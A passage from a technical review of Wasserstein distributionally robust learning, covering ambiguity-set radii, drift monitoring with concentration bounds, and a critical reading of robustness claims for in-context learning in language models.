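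*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains one model to predict the ball's centre and another to predict its radius. The centre need not be the empirical distribution for the guarantee to hold, but the ball must contain the unknown distribution with the stated probability. The paper also distinguishes coverage of the whole distribution from coverage of the certificate for one task, the same distinction that lets Gao use a much smaller radius.

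Data from a second source can narrow the set of distributions considered. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) places one ball around the training data and another around auxiliary data, and keeps only the distributions in both. Suppose the training data have mean 0 and a ball of radius 0.3, and auxiliary data from a neighbouring hospital have mean 0.4 and a ball of radius 0.2. The mean of any distribution in both balls lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

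The second radius must include the distance between the two populations plus a term for sampling error. Selvi and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is usually unknown and that practitioners often choose it by cross-validation, trying several radii on held-out data. If the held-out data come from the same period as the training data, cross-validation finds a good radius for sampling error but gives no information about next year's population. DiRoCA's best-performing radii have a similar limitation, because Felekis and colleagues select them by performance under test noise they generated themselves.

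In high dimensions, the measured distance between two samples can be large even when they come from the same distribution. Two samples of 10,000 points from the same 3,072-dimensional Gaussian are about 75 apart, so a large distance between two years' data may not reflect any change. Splitting one year's data at random and measuring the distance between the halves gives a baseline.

Monitoring can use simpler summaries. Suppose a summary changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If its mean shifts by more than r, the distribution has left the W_1 ball of radius r, and therefore every W_p ball of that radius. For images with 3,072 pixel values, average brightness times √3,072 meets this condition, so a rise of 0.01 in average brightness means the distribution has moved by at least 0.55. However, a population can also leave the ball while its average brightness stays the same.

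When true labels arrive later, the hospital can check the loss itself. For a loss between 0 and 1, the mean over n independent cases exceeds the true mean by more than

√( log(1/a) / (2n) )

with probability at most a. With 1,000 cases and a = 1%, the margin is 0.048. If the certificate is 0.10 and the observed mean loss exceeds 0.148, at least one premise has probably failed. Weekly checks raise the risk of false alarms, so to keep this risk below 1% over a year, the hospital should use a = 0.01/52, which widens the margin to 0.065.

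With a causal model, the hospital can also recompute the noise from new data and compare it with the old noise. A difference may mean that either the environment or the equations have changed, and the hospital often cannot tell which from observation alone. Assigning a few doses at random would test the effect of the dose directly.

### Evidence from larger models

Work on large models in 2025 and 2026 certifies parts of systems or simplified versions of them. The feature-smoothing certificate described earlier covers the CLIP image encoder but not the language model that takes its features as input.

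Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Their theorem concerns a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in real language models, on regression tasks with Gaussian data. The adversary may move the distribution of tasks by ρ in W_2, and the bound is

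worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + C₂·ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

where d is the number of inputs, m the dimension of each attention head and N the number of examples in the prompt. They conclude that the shift a model can tolerate grows like √m, and that the extra examples needed to withstand a shift grow like ρ².

The role of m is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that the proof assistant Lean verified the key derivations, but √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how the slope of the loss depends on m. The lemma that bounds the slope treats the trained model as ridge regression with penalty λ and does not contain m.

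In ridge regression with many more examples than inputs, shrinkage adds an error of about (λ/(N + λ))²·b², where b is the root-mean-square length of the task's coefficients. The adversary can shift the tasks to raise b to b + ρ. With λ = b = ρ = 1 and N = 100, this error rises from about 0.0001 to 0.0004 for every m.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models classified text after seeing a few labeled examples, some with flipped labels. The "safe radius" was the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, the safe radius of Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 7-billion-parameter model had a safe radius of 0.57, slightly below the 3-billion-parameter model's 0.60.

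These numbers are hard to interpret as measures of robustness. The test as described flips at most half the labels, yet some of the reported values are above 0.5. If most labels are wrong, a model that learns from the examples should learn the wrong rule, so high accuracy suggests that it is ignoring the examples. Zhang and colleagues also call accuracy above 70% on clean examples a prerequisite for robustness, but their definition already assigns a safe radius of about zero to models below that level.

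They describe the experiment as a qualitative stress test because flipping labels does not correspond to a W_2 ball of tasks. The experiment provides no certificate for any of the 21 models.
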